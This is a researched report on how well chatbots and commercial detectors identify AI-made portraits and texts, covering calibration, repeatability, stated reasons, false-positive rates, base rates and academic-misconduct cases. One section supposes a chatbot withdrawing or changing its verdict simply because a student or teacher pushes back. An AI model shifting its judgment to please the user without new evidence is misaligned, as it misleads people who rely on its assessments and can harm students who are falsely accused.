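| Brier score if it had always written its own success rate | 0.083 | 0.070 |

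Fable's Brier score of 0.070 is the best in the study, mostly because its verdicts were right so often. The same verdicts with a confidence of 92% for every portrait would have scored just as well. Fable did state lower confidence when it was wrong, but its confidence was also too low in general, and the two effects cancelled out. Sol's score did improve a little because it varied its confidence.

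Sol and Fable both stated fairly high confidence even when they were wrong. Sol's confidence averaged about 85% on its errors. All 15 of Fable's errors were real photographs that it called AI-made, with a mean confidence of about 74%.

Sol's gap of 0.1 points compares its mean confidence across all 198 portraits, two-thirds of which were AI-made, with an accuracy that gives real and AI-made portraits equal weight. Sol judged 90.9% of all the portraits correctly, and using that figure makes the gap about 2 points. For Llama, which missed most of the AI portraits, the same calculation widens the gap from 29 points to about 43. A model's confidence may therefore match its accuracy on one mix of real and AI-made items but not on another.

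The adults rated their confidence on a five-point scale after the test, and those who felt surer also tended to score higher (rank correlation 0.38). This correlation compares different people, whereas the models' figures compare individual verdicts, so the study cannot show whether people or models judge their own reliability better.

### Confidence about text, and about authors

There is less evidence on the confidence that newer models state when judging text. Desai and colleagues asked what share of a text was AI-written, not how confident the model was, so their results can't be compared with those for portraits. Their appendix has a calibration plot for Pangram 4.1, the trained detector, which was rarely wrong when it reported AI. The plot covers only Pangram's score, so it isn't evidence about the percentages ChatGPT or Claude give.

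The same paper also reports models' confidence on another task, naming the person who wrote a human text. Claude Fable 5.2 was underconfident, with a mean confidence of 17% and an accuracy of 27% on recently published writing. It gave a confidence of 25% or more for a quarter of its answers, and 87% of those were right, which implies that only about 7% of the rest were. It gave a wrong name with a confidence of at least 80% in 0.3% of its answers, compared with 5.1% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. DeepSeek had the highest average confidence of the models tested, despite being the least accurate.

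When Fable names a text's author, its stated confidence is excellent at separating right answers from wrong ones, but that result can't be carried over to judging whether a text is AI-made. Naming an author depends largely on whether the model has seen much of that person's writing, and models were good at reporting which authors were familiar to them. A model judging whether an unknown student wrote an essay has no such familiarity to report.

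### Asking the same question again

A cautious user might ignore a chatbot's stated confidence and ask the same question several times. Kim and colleagues ran their portrait test six times per model, changing the four labelled example portraits each time. On average, a model changed its answer at least once on 25.7% of the portraits. The rate was 11.4% for Claude Fable 5, 31.0% for GPT-5.5 and 36.7% for GPT-5.6 Terra.

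These figures count any change across six passes, so any two passes differ less often. They also combine the effect of the new examples with the models' own run-to-run variation. The researchers reran the unchanged prompt with four June models, which helps to separate the two.

| Model | Answers that changed with the same prompt | Answers that changed with different examples |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.5% | 6.8% |
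| Qwen3-VL | 2.0% | 6.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 9.1% | 11.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 11.6% | 14.4% |

The examples clearly influenced Claude and Qwen. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 varied nearly as much when the prompt stayed the same, although updates by OpenAI may explain part of this. Ordinary chat apps usually allow more randomness than these tests did.

Example portraits can also shift a model's overall score. GPT-5.5's balanced accuracy ranged from 72.3% to 89.0% depending on which examples it saw, and GPT-5.6 Sol's fell to 84.5% with one set. Even when a model's score is steady, its individual verdicts can change. Google's Gemma 4 and Alibaba's Qwen3.5-Flash changed their answers on about 30% of the portraits but scored almost the same in every pass, because new errors replaced old ones.

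On text, the strongest models were more repeatable. When Desai and colleagues gave each model the same 190 documents twice, with the same prompt, Claude Opus 5.5 changed four of its verdicts on prose, and GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Carbon changed two each. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash changed 15, or about 8%.

If repeated answers disagree, the user learns that the item is close to the model's dividing line and that a single answer would have been partly luck. Agreement is less informative, because repeating a question averages out random variation but doesn't remove a model's bias. Claude Opus 4.8 was among the most consistent models in the portrait test, changing its answer on 14.8% of portraits, yet it called more than two-thirds of the real photographs AI-made. Asking it five times about one of those misjudged photographs would usually have produced the same wrong answer each time. Salamon and colleagues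 found the opposite error when they showed six models one portrait by OpenAI's GPT-Image-1.5 five times each, and four of the models called it real every time.

### Leading questions and disagreement

Users rarely ask neutral questions. A teacher may write, "I'm sure this student cheated. Is this AI?" Such a remark could plausibly make the model more likely to answer "AI" without making it better at distinguishing AI-made work from human work.

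The experiments on confidence and repeatability don't measure whether a model shifts its verdict towards the answer a user seems to want, because they all asked a neutral question and judged the first answer. The nearest test is a small pilot by Kim and colleagues, who told four models to answer as a typical person in their twenties or sixties would. On 60 portraits, no model changed more than 6.7% of its verdicts from the neutral prompt, and mean confidence moved by at most 3.8 points. The role-play had no clear effect, since GPT-5.5 changed 9.1% of its answers even when the prompt stayed the same. But the assigned ages didn't suggest which answer the user wanted.

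Pushback raises a similar problem. Suppose a student replies "I wrote this myself, look again" and the chatbot apologises and withdraws its verdict. The only new input is the student's message, so the reversal is evidence about the essay only if that message included evidence, such as an earlier draft. The same is true when a teacher objects to a verdict of "human" and the chatbot then finds signs of AI.

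A user can test whether a chatbot's verdict depends on what it is told by submitting the same item in two new conversations, saying in one that the item is AI-made and in the other that it is genuine. If the verdict changes to match the claim, it is worthless. If it stays the same, the user has ruled out one source of error but still needs to know how often the model is right.

### What the stated reasons describe

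Desai and colleagues reproduce Claude Opus 5.5's detailed explanation of its verdict on one human-written story. The story is about a butterfly whose beauty makes it lonely and who wants to be "a catterpillar, anomonoyous and free". Opus quoted this line, called the wish an unusual, intuitive idea, and concluded that the author was human, probably young, and writing from feeling.

A chatbot can quote the story accurately in its explanation and still be wrong that an unusual wish is a sign of a human author, or that the wish influenced its verdict. Anyone can check the quotation, but the other two claims are much harder to establish.

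Salamon and colleagues mainly checked whether the features the models cited were present in the images. Six models each judged ten face images (five real and five AI-made) five times and explained their answers, which gave 48 usable verdicts per model. One researcher compared the explanations with the images and found no invented flaws, although earlier research had led the team to expect them. GPT-5.2, for instance, correctly pointed to odd object shapes, unnatural textures and blurred backgrounds.

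The six models were right 207 times and wrong 81 times, and the paper describes the reasoning behind the wrong verdicts as coherent too. If every explanation is sensible, sensible explanations don't help a user spot the wrong verdicts. This seems to weaken the researchers' claim that the explanations are a sign of "genuine forensic reasoning". The audit also relied on one person's opinion of ten images, and the paper acknowledges the risk of bias.

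### Reasons that fit either verdict

Kim and colleagues used GPT-5.4 mini to sort a much larger set of explanations, 3,738 one-sentence reasons from their portrait experiment, by the features each one mentioned. The model was not told which verdicts were right. Because it was also one of the models under test, the researchers compared its sorting with a simple keyword search, which gave similar results.

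Over-smoothness was the most common reason, appearing in 49.4% of the explanations. Skin texture, a "too perfect" look, lighting and a natural overall impression each appeared in more than 40%. None of the explanations expressed doubt or intuition, whereas 49.1% of the human participants ticked a box to say that they had gone by feeling. The models had been told to give one short sentence and people were given a checklist, so the comparison is loose. Still, the chatbots gave the same kind of confident visual description for guesses as for better-founded verdicts.

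When models mentioned over-smoothness, their accuracy was 24.4 points above average on AI-made portraits but 77.6 points below average on real ones. The combined figure, 13.2 points above average, conceals this difference. The words "natural" and "realistic" showed the reverse pattern, with accuracy 73.0 points below average on AI-made portraits and 17.1 points above average on real ones.

This happens because the reason a model gives matches its verdict. It describes the skin in a portrait as too smooth when it answers "AI" and as natural when it answers "REAL", whether or not the portrait is AI-made. A photographer whose genuine portrait a chatbot flags will therefore read much the same explanation as someone caught faking one.

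The reasons were somewhat informative, however, in a fairer comparison that treats "AI" and "REAL" verdicts separately. Among "AI" verdicts, those that mentioned over-smoothness were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those that didn't. Among "REAL" verdicts, the difference was 25.9 points for mentioning skin texture but only 3.5 points for mentioning a natural look, which is too small to distinguish from zero. Specific observations seem to be worth more than general impressions. But the comparison pools all 19 models, so some of the benefit could arise because better models mention these features more often.

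A model can also give a wrong reason for a right verdict. One correctly flagged an AI portrait but attributed it to StyleGAN2, an older generator that the researchers had not used. People's reasons can be unreliable too. Of the nine visual clues on the human checklist, only texture was associated with higher accuracy after the researchers adjusted for age, sex and device. People who said they had looked at the eyes did slightly worse.

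Explanations about text follow a similar pattern. *Using LLMs to Detect LLM-Generated Texts* used GPT-5.6 Sol and word lists to find recurring reasons in 840 verdicts by six models. DeepSeek-V3 cited the detail and coherence of an AI-written answer about medical malpractice as signs of a human author. The newer DeepSeek-V4-Pro correctly called the same answer AI-made, citing its predictable transitions and even tone.

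Mixtral, an older model, mentioned coherence in 83.3% of its explanations when it caught an AI text and in 85.6% when it mistook one for human, so mentioning coherence did not indicate whether Mixtral was right. Other reasons were more informative. GPT-4o mentioned structure or formatting in 91.4% of its explanations for the AI texts it caught and in 33.3% for those it missed. Specific examples and technical detail often misled models, which took them as signs of human expertise even though an AI can easily supply them. These results come from only 20 prompts, and no human coder checked them.

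### Agreement between models, and what drives a verdict

The newest models agree with each other much more closely. Desai and colleagues compared, in pairs, the explanations that Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon gave for about 2,850 documents. The overlap scores below run from 0 to 1, where 1 means two explanations made exactly the same points. The "same reading" column gives the share of points raised by both models that they took as pointing the same way for the same reason.

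| Question | Same verdict | Overlap in evidence | Same reading of shared evidence | Overlap in deciding points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the prose? | 96–97% | 0.74–0.81 | 84–88% | 0.63–0.68 |
| Who had the ideas? | 97–98% | 0.85–0.92 | 63–76% | 0.54–0.64 |

The models mostly cited the same features and usually interpreted them the same way, but they agreed less on which features had been decisive. Their reasons also fit earlier research on AI writing. They treated hedged claims as a sign of AI prose, openly stated morals as a sign of AI ideas, and precise technical detail as a sign of human ideas.

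Opus 5.5 compared the explanations, even though some were its own. Two people who had seen its groupings checked its work on up to 32 documents and mostly agreed with it. More fundamentally, models can give matching reasons because they have learned the same beliefs about AI writing, perhaps from the same articles on how to spot it, so their agreement is not independent evidence.

Agreement also doesn't show whether the reasons affected the verdict. In the portrait experiment, the reasons came after the verdict, so they could not have influenced it. Desai and colleagues had their models list the evidence first. In their comparison of prompts, this helped GPT-6.1 Sol judge whose ideas a text contained but not who had written the prose.

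The most direct way to test whether a stated reason matters is to change the feature it cites and ask again. When the same team changed the dates in texts, Opus 5.5 hardly changed its verdicts, although it sometimes cites dates as a reason, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash changed many of its verdicts on ideas. A user can run a similar test by removing the dates from an essay or correcting its spelling, then submitting it in a new conversation. If the verdict changes, the feature probably mattered, provided the model gives the same verdict each time it sees the unaltered text.

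## Detector error rates and what a flag proves

Schools and publishers that want more reliable evidence than a chatbot's opinion often buy a trained detector. The best detectors now flag very few texts that a person wrote alone. Still, how much a flag from a detector or a chatbot proves depends on how common AI-made texts are among those checked.

### OpenAI's classifier and Turnitin

OpenAI released a free detector in January 2023, two months after ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (2023), it caught 26% of the AI-written texts in a difficult English test set and wrongly flagged 9% of the human ones, even though the company had set the cutoff high to limit false accusations. OpenAI withdrew it that July because of its "low rate of accuracy". Mount Royal University's *Advisory* (2026), which recommends against AI detection, still cites the 9%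 figure and repeats another university's statement that other tools have a similar rate. Current commercial detectors wrongly flag a much smaller share of human texts.

Turnitin, whose plagiarism checker many universities use, launched its AI detector in spring 2023. That May, Turnitin (2023) reported a false-positive rate below 1% for whole documents, based on a test of 800,000 academic papers written before ChatGPT. The figure covers only documents in which the tool reports more than 20% AI writing. Lower scores were wrong more often, so Turnitin marked them with an asterisk, and since July 2024 it has shown the asterisk without a number. It also raised the minimum document length from 150 words to 300. Pangram's *All About False Positives in AI Detectors* cites a rate of 0.51% from a more recent Turnitin white paper, or about one human-written paper in 200.

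Turnitin also gives a "false positive rate" of about 4% for single sentences. Chechitelli explains in *Understanding the false positive rate for sentences* that this is the chance that a highlighted sentence was written by a human. A false-positive rate is actually the share of human-written sentences that the tool flags. The 4% is an average over documents that included plenty of AI writing, and 54% of the wrongly highlighted sentences were right next to AI writing. It doesn't apply to an essay that a student wrote without AI, where every highlighted sentence is a mistake.

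### Independent tests of Pangram and GPTZero

Two outside tests compare the leading commercial tools. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) used 1,992 human passages in six genres, from reviews to novels, and matching passages from four AI models. The research group Epoch AI tested the versions available in June 2026 on 495 passages by 99 established authors. It also had three AI models write pairs of pieces on the same topic, first in the style of an author whose work they had just read, then from a plain prompt.

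| | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human passages flagged, 2025 test (range over genres) | 0–0.8% | 0–2.4% | 0–2.2% |
| Human passages flagged, June 2026 | 0 of 495 | 0 of 495 | 19 of 495 |
| Plain AI passages missed, June 2026 | 0 of 297 | 2 of 297 | 1 of 297 |
| Style imitations missed, June 2026 | 30 of 297 | 32 of 297 | 53 of 297 |

The 2025 figures somewhat overstate how accurate the detectors are in ordinary use. Jabarian and Imas chose the best cutoff for each detector in each genre, using the same passages they then tested it on. On a scale from 0 to 1, Pangram's cutoff was 0.0021 for restaurant reviews and 1.0000 for novels. Ordinary users don't tune a detector like this. Epoch AI used the default verdicts, which are closer to what a teacher sees.

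Zero errors in 495 passages is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 0.6%, and the test is weaker still because Epoch's passages came in groups of five by the same author. Larger samples are more convincing. Pangram made no errors on the 9,687 trusted documents that Desai and colleagues used. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) reports that Pangram 4 flagged two of 20,100 web pages from a control period, which the study treated as free of AI text.

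The detectors miss far more when someone tries to disguise the text. All three did worst on imitations of scientific writing, missing 24% to 29% of them. Language also affects detection. Pangram 4 caught only 70.8% of the machine-written texts in the web study's non-English benchmark.

Detectors built by academic researchers can also make many more errors on texts unlike those they were trained on. Pudasaini, Lillis and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails*, trained classifiers on 30 measurable features of language, such as vocabulary and punctuation. These did very well on texts from the collection used to train them and much worse on other collections, where different features mattered. Baidya, Baidya and Chawla (2026), in *Detecting the Machine*, found the same drop in larger neural detectors that had been nearly perfect on familiar material. Neither team tested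 Pangram, GPTZero or Turnitin, whose training data may be more varied. Still, a school should ask whether a published error rate was measured on writing like its students'.

### Admissions essays from before ChatGPT

The best evidence on the kind of writing students do comes from *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, September 2026). The researchers obtained 7,462 applications to an American master's programme in public policy, each with five short essays. Applicants in the first three rounds, from 2020 to 2022, could not realistically have used ChatGPT, which came out one day before the 2022 deadline, so the researchers counted every flag from those years as an error.

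Both detectors can label a text "AI", "human" or "mixed", and GPTZero adds a confidence level. The table gives the range of yearly false-positive rates under a strict and a loose count of flags. An applicant counts as flagged if at least one of their essays was flagged.

| What counts as a flag | Essays wrongly flagged | Applicants wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPTZero: "AI" with high confidence | 0.1–0.3% | 0.5–1.4% |
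| GPTZero: "AI" or "mixed", any confidence | 1.0–1.6% | 4.7–6.8% |
| Pangram: "AI" | 0.0–0.1% | 0.2–0.5% |
| Pangram: "AI" or "mixed" | 1.4–2.8% | 6.3–11.9% |

A school that treats "mixed" as proof of AI use therefore accepts a false-positive rate many times higher than the advertised one. For 2022, counting "mixed" results raised Pangram's rate from 0.1% of essays to 2.8%. The strict label alone wrongly flagged 0.3% of applicants on average, or roughly 0.06% of essays, which is about 15 times the 0.004% that Pangram states for academic essays. The version and the material may differ, and the number of errors is small, but the gap is a good reason to prefer outside measurements.

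The last column also shows how the risk grows when one person submits several texts. If errors are random, a rate of 2.8% per essay would flag about 13% of applicants with five essays at least once, close to the 11.9% that Isley and colleagues observed. Under the same assumption, a student who hands in 40 honest papers over a degree has about an 18% chance of at least one flag at Turnitin's rate of 0.51%. If errors instead cluster on certain writing styles, fewer students will be flagged, but those students will be flagged repeatedly.

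When someone pastes a document into a detector, text that the writer didn't produce can affect the label. The application files contained page headers, formatting marks and sometimes the essay question. When the researchers removed this material, the labels of 1,015 essays changed, 865 of them from AI to non-AI. Nobody knows how many of the original labels were wrong.

### People writing in a second language

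The best-known criticism of detectors comes from a 2023 study by Weixin Liang and colleagues. They ran seven detectors on 91 essays that people had written for TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, and on essays by American eighth-graders. On average, the detectors flagged 61.3% of the TOEFL essays as AI-written and almost none of the American ones. At least one detector flagged 89 of the 91 TOEFL essays, and all seven flagged 18.

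The researchers traced this to perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts each next word. AI text tends to be predictable, as does writing by people with a limited vocabulary. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025), a thesis that reprints the study, describes an experiment that supports this explanation. The detectors flagged far fewer of the TOEFL essays after ChatGPT enriched their vocabulary, and more of the American essays after ChatGPT simplified them.

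Later evidence on this bias is mostly reassuring. According to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026), Turnitin replied that its tool showed a significant gap only on texts shorter than its 300-word minimum. That is a vendor's claim, but Isley and colleagues also found no sign of a higher false-positive rate among international applicants or those who had taken an English test. However, these applicants were competing for a selective programme and probably wrote better English than many learners, and there were too few detection errors to rule out a modest gap.

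The cause Liang's team identified doesn't apply everywhere either. Pangram does not use perplexity, according to Epoch AI, although GPTZero does. And *Different Time, Different Language* (2026) reports the opposite pattern in Czech, where essays by non-native speakers were less predictable on average than those by native speakers.

The detectors in the 2023 study had their highest false-positive rates on writing by students who learned English later. This may still be true of old or free tools, but the admissions data do not show it for current versions of GPTZero and Pangram. Some recent advice does not reflect this difference, such as Do's claim in *AI detectors and the fairness gap* that false-positive rates are worst "precisely on the writing of students who learned English later". Comparing groups is also difficult because they may differ in subject and writing habits as well as in command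 of English. *Style as a Confound* (2026) tries to avoid this problem by comparing the original and language-edited versions of the same academic texts.

There is less evidence about other groups. Mount Royal expects detectors to flag neurodivergent students more often because some write in a formal, regular style. This is plausible, but *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* describes the existing evidence about autistic writers as anecdotal.

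### From an error rate to a probability

Suppose a detector catches 90% of AI-made essays and wrongly flags 1% of human ones. If 100 of 1,000 essays are AI-made, it flags 90 of those and nine of the 900 human essays, so 90 of its 99 flags are right, or about 91%. If only 20 are AI-made, the same error rates produce 18 correct flags and about ten wrong ones, so about 65% of flags are right.

The general rule follows in a few steps. Write b for the base rate, the share of checked items that are AI-made. As before, H is the share of AI-made items that the judge flags and F is its false-positive rate. By the definition of conditional probability:

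P(AI-made, given a flag) = b × H / P(flag)

P(genuine, given a flag) = (1 − b) × F / P(flag)

Dividing the first line by the second removes P(flag) and leaves Bayes' rule in its odds form:

odds after a flag = [b / (1 − b)] × [H / F]

The first bracket is the odds, before the check, that the item was AI-made. The second is the likelihood ratio, which measures how strong the flag is as evidence. A probability equals the odds divided by one plus the odds. In the example, the likelihood ratio is 90. With a base rate of 10%, the starting odds are 1 to 9, so the odds after a flag are 90/9, or 10 to 1, which is a probability of 91%.

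The table applies the rule to that example, to OpenAI's old classifier, and to two chatbots, using the chatbots' rates on the portraits in Kim and colleagues' July 2026 experiment. The last four columns give, for each base rate, the chance that a flagged item is AI-made.

| Judge | H | F | Likelihood ratio | 2% | 5% | 10% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 2023 classifier (text) | 26% | 9% | 2.9 | 6% | 13% | 24% | 74% |
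| Claude Fable 5 (portraits) | 100% | 22.7% | 4.4 | 8% | 19% | 33% | 81% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (portraits) | 87.1% | 1.5% | 58 | 54% | 75% | 87% | 98% |
| Example detector | 90% | 1% | 90 | 65% | 83% | 91% | 99% |

Fable flagged all 132 AI-made portraits, but where 5% of portraits are AI-made, four out of five of its flags would be wrong. Its "REAL" verdicts are much more reliable, because it gave none of them to a fake. A judge that leans heavily towards "AI" is more reliable when it answers "REAL".

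Sol's 75% is very uncertain because it rests on one wrongly flagged photograph out of 66. That result is compatible with a true false-positive rate anywhere from about 0.04%, at which a flag would be right 99% of the time, to 8%, at which it would be right 36% of the time. When false positives are rare, a test needs many genuine items to estimate precisely how often a flag is right.

Evasion makes flags less trustworthy as well as less frequent, because it reduces the number of correct flags but not the number of false ones. Mount Royal cites a 2024 study by Perkins and colleagues in which simple changes, such as added spelling mistakes, cut the share of AI texts that Turnitin detected from 50% to 7.9%. If 10% of a class's essays were AI-written, every AI user made such changes, and the tool still flagged 1% of honest essays, only 47% of flags would be correct.

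A detector can wrongly accuse many people even when most of its flags are right. According to Do, Vanderbilt University ran about 75,000 papers through Turnitin in a year and calculated that a 1% error rate meant about 750 false flags. If a tenth of those papers had been AI-made and the tool had caught 90% of them, 91% of its flags would have been right, but at that error rate it would still have flagged 675 human-written papers.

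### A "90%" in a different setting

The meaning of a chatbot's stated confidence also depends on the base rate. Suppose a chatbot's "AI" verdicts at 90% confidence are correct 90% of the time on a test in which half the items are AI-made. The verdict raises the odds that an item is AI-made from 1 to 1 to 9 to 1, so it has a likelihood ratio of 9.

Now suppose an editor uses the same chatbot on submissions of which 5% are AI-made. The odds that an item is AI-made start at 1 to 19 and rise to 9 to 19 after the chatbot's answer, which is a chance of about 32%. For the answer to justify 90% confidence here, it would have had to be right 99.4% of the time on the balanced test. This correction assumes that the human and AI items are otherwise like those in the test, which an editor can rarely confirm.

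### Estimating the base rate

*Heads we win, tails you lose* (Bassett, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2026) argues that schools should not use AI detectors at all, partly because nobody can check a result when the true author is unknown. According to Mount Royal University's summary of the paper's calculation for a detector like the one in the example, the chance that a flag is correct ranges from below 50% to above 95%, depending on how many students used AI. The university adds that an institution "has no way to tell which" figure applies.

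A school can't observe the base rate, b, which is the share of essays that are AI-written, but it can observe how many essays the detector flags. If the detector's false-positive rate is F, the share of flags that are wrong is (1 − b) × F divided by the share of essays flagged, so it can't be more than F divided by the share flagged. By mid-May 2023, Turnitin had flagged 9.6% of 38.5 million submissions as more than 20% AI-written. If its false-positive rate was 1%, at most about one in ten of those flags was wrong. Some of the correct flags will have been for AI use that the teacher allowed.

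The admissions data put tighter limits on the share of flags that are wrong. GPTZero labelled 29.4% of the 2025 essays "AI" with high confidence, while its highest yearly error rate before ChatGPT was 0.3%. If that rate still held, about 1% of the 2025 flags were wrong. Pangram's "mixed" label is much weaker evidence. Pangram gave it to 2.7% of the essays in 2022, when it should have given it to none, and to 11.3% in 2025, so up to 24% of the 2025 "mixed" labels could be false.

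These limits assume that people write today as they did before ChatGPT. Bassett and colleagues object that students now read a lot of AI text and may pick up its habits, which would raise the false-positive rate without anyone noticing. This could be tested with essays that today's students write under supervision, but not with old ones. The supervised essays would also be a better test set for a school than anything in a vendor's archive. The limits are also averages over many thousands of essays, whereas in a class of 30 where nobody used AI, every flag is wrong.

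The right base rate also depends on what counts as AI-made. In a 2026 survey of British undergraduates that Do cites, 94% used generative AI for assessed work, but only 12% put AI-generated text straight into their submissions. Using 94% as the base rate for fully AI-written text would make a flag look like far stronger evidence than it is. Even 12% may be too high for any one essay, because the students who did this may have done it in only one of their essays.

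A teacher who checks only suspicious essays has a higher base rate of AI-written work, which makes each flag more reliable if the suspicion has a separate source, such as a student who can't explain the argument. If the teacher became suspicious because the prose was smooth and formulaic, the detector is probably reacting to the same qualities, so raising the starting odds for the style and then multiplying by the full likelihood ratio counts the same evidence twice.

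### Choosing a threshold

Most detectors produce a score and flag text that scores above a chosen cutoff. A higher cutoff falsely flags fewer human writers but misses more AI text, and the default is not always sensible. *Who Writes What* (2025) reports false-positive rates for older, openly available detectors on a large public benchmark. Fast-DetectGPT flagged 23.2% of the human texts at a cutoff of 0.5 and 1.7% at 0.95. LLMDet still flagged 75.3% at 0.95. A score of 0.95 from such a tool does not mean there is a 95% chance that the text is AI-made.

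Suppose a school considers a false accusation K times as bad as a missed AI essay. It should accuse a student only if the odds that AI wrote the essay are above K to 1, because only then is the expected harm of staying silent greater than that of accusing. If K is 20, the probability must be above 95%. By Bayes' rule, the minimum likelihood ratio for a flag is K × (1 − b) / b, where b is the base rate, or the share of essays written by AI. At a base rate of 10%, the minimum is 180, so a detector that catches 90% of AI essays may wrongly flag no more than 0.5% of human ones. At a base rate of 2%, the limit falls to 0.09%. To show with reasonable confidence that a detector meets the 0.09% limit, a tester would need to run it on more than 3,000 human essays without a false flag.

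Jabarian and Imas suggest a simpler procedure called a policy cap. The school sets the highest false-positive rate it will accept, adjusts each detector's cutoff to stay within it, and compares how much AI text each detector still catches. With a cap of 0.5%, only Pangram among their four detectors kept its ability to catch AI text. The cap is better than their default method, which maximises H minus F and so weighs a percentage point of false accusations the same as a percentage point of misses. But the cap doesn't account for the base rate, the share of essays that are AI-made. If a detector catches 90% of AI text and wrongly flags 0.5% of human text, a flag is right 95% of the time when 10% of essays are AI-made, and 79% of the time when 2% are.

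Overall accuracy scores can hide poor performance at strict cutoffs. Researchers often report AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a random AI text higher than a random human one, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. In *A Practical Examination of AI-Generated Text Detectors for Large Language Models*, Tufts, Zhao and Li (2024) describe a detector with an AUROC of 0.89 that caught less than 20% of AI texts when allowed to flag only 1% of human ones. They argue that detection at a fixed, low false-positive rate should be the standard measure, and they are clearly right when it comes to accusations against individuals.

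How to treat a "mixed" label is also a threshold decision. Epoch AI counted it as a miss when the text was wholly AI-made. Counting it as a catch would have cut Pangram's misses on style imitations from 10.1% to 6.1%, but the admissions essays show that this choice also leads to more false accusations. The score is more informative than the flag, because an essay just above the cutoff is weaker evidence than one far above it. A single likelihood ratio for all flags therefore overstates the evidence from borderline ones.

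### When two detectors agree

Some universities advise staff to confirm a flag with a second detector. If the two tools made their errors independently, two flags with likelihood ratios of 90 each would combine to a ratio of 8,100, and even at a base rate of 2% the probability that the essay was AI-made would be more than 99%.

Detectors look at the same words, however, and often learn from similar examples. The second flag's likelihood ratio therefore has to take the first flag into account:

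P(second flags, given AI-made and a first flag) / P(second flags, given human and a first flag)

Suppose the second detector flags 95% of the AI essays that the first one caught, and also half of the human essays that the first one wrongly flagged, because both tools mistake the same plain style for AI writing. The second flag then has a likelihood ratio of only 1.9. At a base rate of 2%, it raises the probability that an essay is AI-written from 65% to 78%.

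The TOEFL essays show how strongly detectors' errors can coincide. If the seven detectors had erred independently, their average false-positive rate of 61.3% means that all seven should have flagged at most about three of the 91 essays. All seven flagged 18. Of these human-written essays, 89 were flagged by at least one detector, which shows the danger of trying one detector after another until one flags the text.

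Current detectors do separate human from AI text in controlled tests, so Bassett and colleagues are too harsh when they compare agreement among detectors to agreement among phrenologists, who claimed to read character from the shape of the skull. A second detector can be useful for clearing people. In the web study, an openly available detector flagged 1,593 of the 20,100 control pages, and Pangram flagged none of those 1,593. This means that a much better detector can be used to overrule a poor one. It doesn't prove that the two detectors' errors are independent, because Pangram made so few that chance alone would probably have produced no overlap.

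A chatbot asked to confirm a detector's flag also judges the wording, so a plain or formulaic style can mislead it too. A document's edit history can add more evidence, because it records when and how the student typed the essay, whatever the style.

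## Accusations in schools and universities

In May 2023 Jared Mumm, an instructor at Texas A&M University-Commerce, asked ChatGPT whether it had written his students' assignments, and believed the answers. He told his animal science class that he pasted their work into ChatGPT and it "will tell me if the program generated the content", according to The Independent's *Texas professor misuses ChatGPT and fails most of class for AI plagiarism*. Inside Higher Ed reported that he told the whole class to expect a temporary grade of "X", for incomplete, and threatened to give zeros to those he judged guilty.

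Students protested, and Mumm later reversed his position, the local radio station KETR reported in *ChatGPT episode at A&M-Commerce receives national attention on social media* (2023). Texas A&M University-Commerce said that nobody failed the class or missed graduation because of the episode. Mumm cleared several students, and one student admitted using ChatGPT in the course. Several others chose to write a new assignment, which gave them a grade but did not establish who had written the original work.

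The one admission does not show that the method works, because ChatGPT has no record of what it has written, and a chatbot that answers yes for every essay will be right about any that were AI-written. Mumm could have checked the method by pasting in essays written before ChatGPT existed. The university said afterwards that it was working to adopt AI detection tools. Most of the later cases with the fullest public records began with such a tool, usually Turnitin's.

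### What the accusation rests on

Plagiarism is easier to prove than AI use because the accuser can produce the source. Goldbach (2026), who spent a decade building plagiarism-detection tools, writes in *Universities cannot grade AI-era writing from the final paper* that a matched sentence with a publication date held up in a hearing, whereas an AI detector gives a number with no explanation.

Suspicion often starts with work that seems too good. Orion Newby, a first-year student at Adelphi University in New York State, wrote a history essay that the university considered "too advanced" for his stage, according to Newsday. Newby is autistic, and a tutor from Adelphi's support programme had helped him with the essay. Tutoring could explain the essay's unexpected quality, but it doesn't obviously explain Turnitin's score of 100%.

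The table lists Newby's case alongside others whose outcomes are known. Five come from *AI and academic misconduct* (2025), a set of case summaries published by the Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA), the student ombudsman for England and Wales. The OIA chose the five for the lessons they offer, so they don't show how often universities get such cases wrong.

| Case | Tool behind the accusation | Other evidence against the student | Outcome |
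|---|---|---|---|
| Texas A&M University-Commerce class | ChatGPT | None reported | Several cleared, one admission, several rewrote |
| Newby, Adelphi University | Turnitin (100%) | Essay seemed too advanced | Court annulled the finding |
| Paramedic student, Australian Catholic University | Turnitin (84%) | None, according to the student | Cleared |
| OIA: autistic student | Unnamed detector | Comparison with other essays | Zero, then cleared on reconsideration |
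| OIA: student questioned long after submission | Turnitin | Poor answers in an oral examination | Complaint upheld, fresh hearing recommended |
| OIA: student with an outside tutor | Turnitin | Disputed "admission" | Partly upheld, but finding of collusion stood |
| OIA: postgraduate student | Turnitin | References that did not exist | University offered a fresh hearing |
| OIA: dissertation student | None named | Student admitted undeclared AI use | Zero stood |

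Only the Texas accusation relied on a chatbot. Turnitin's trained detector differs from a chatbot because testers can measure its error rate on student essays and the university can give the student the report it relied on. But a report may still give an accused student little evidence to respond to. When the paramedic student asked for more evidence, the university sent back the original essay, which was the same as the Turnitin report but without the highlighting.

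The cases with the strongest evidence didn't depend on the score. The dissertation student told the examiners about the AI use, and anyone can check whether a reference exists. But even invented references can have explanations other than AI use. The postgraduate student blamed muddled notes, and supplied the correct sources and earlier versions of the essay. The OIA was concerned that the university hadn't explained why this didn't persuade it.

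### The notice and the burden of proof

Under the OIA's *Casework note*, a university that decides to pursue a suspicion should tell the student in writing which rule they may have broken and why it thinks so, and hand over all relevant evidence, including any detector report. The burden of proof is on the university.

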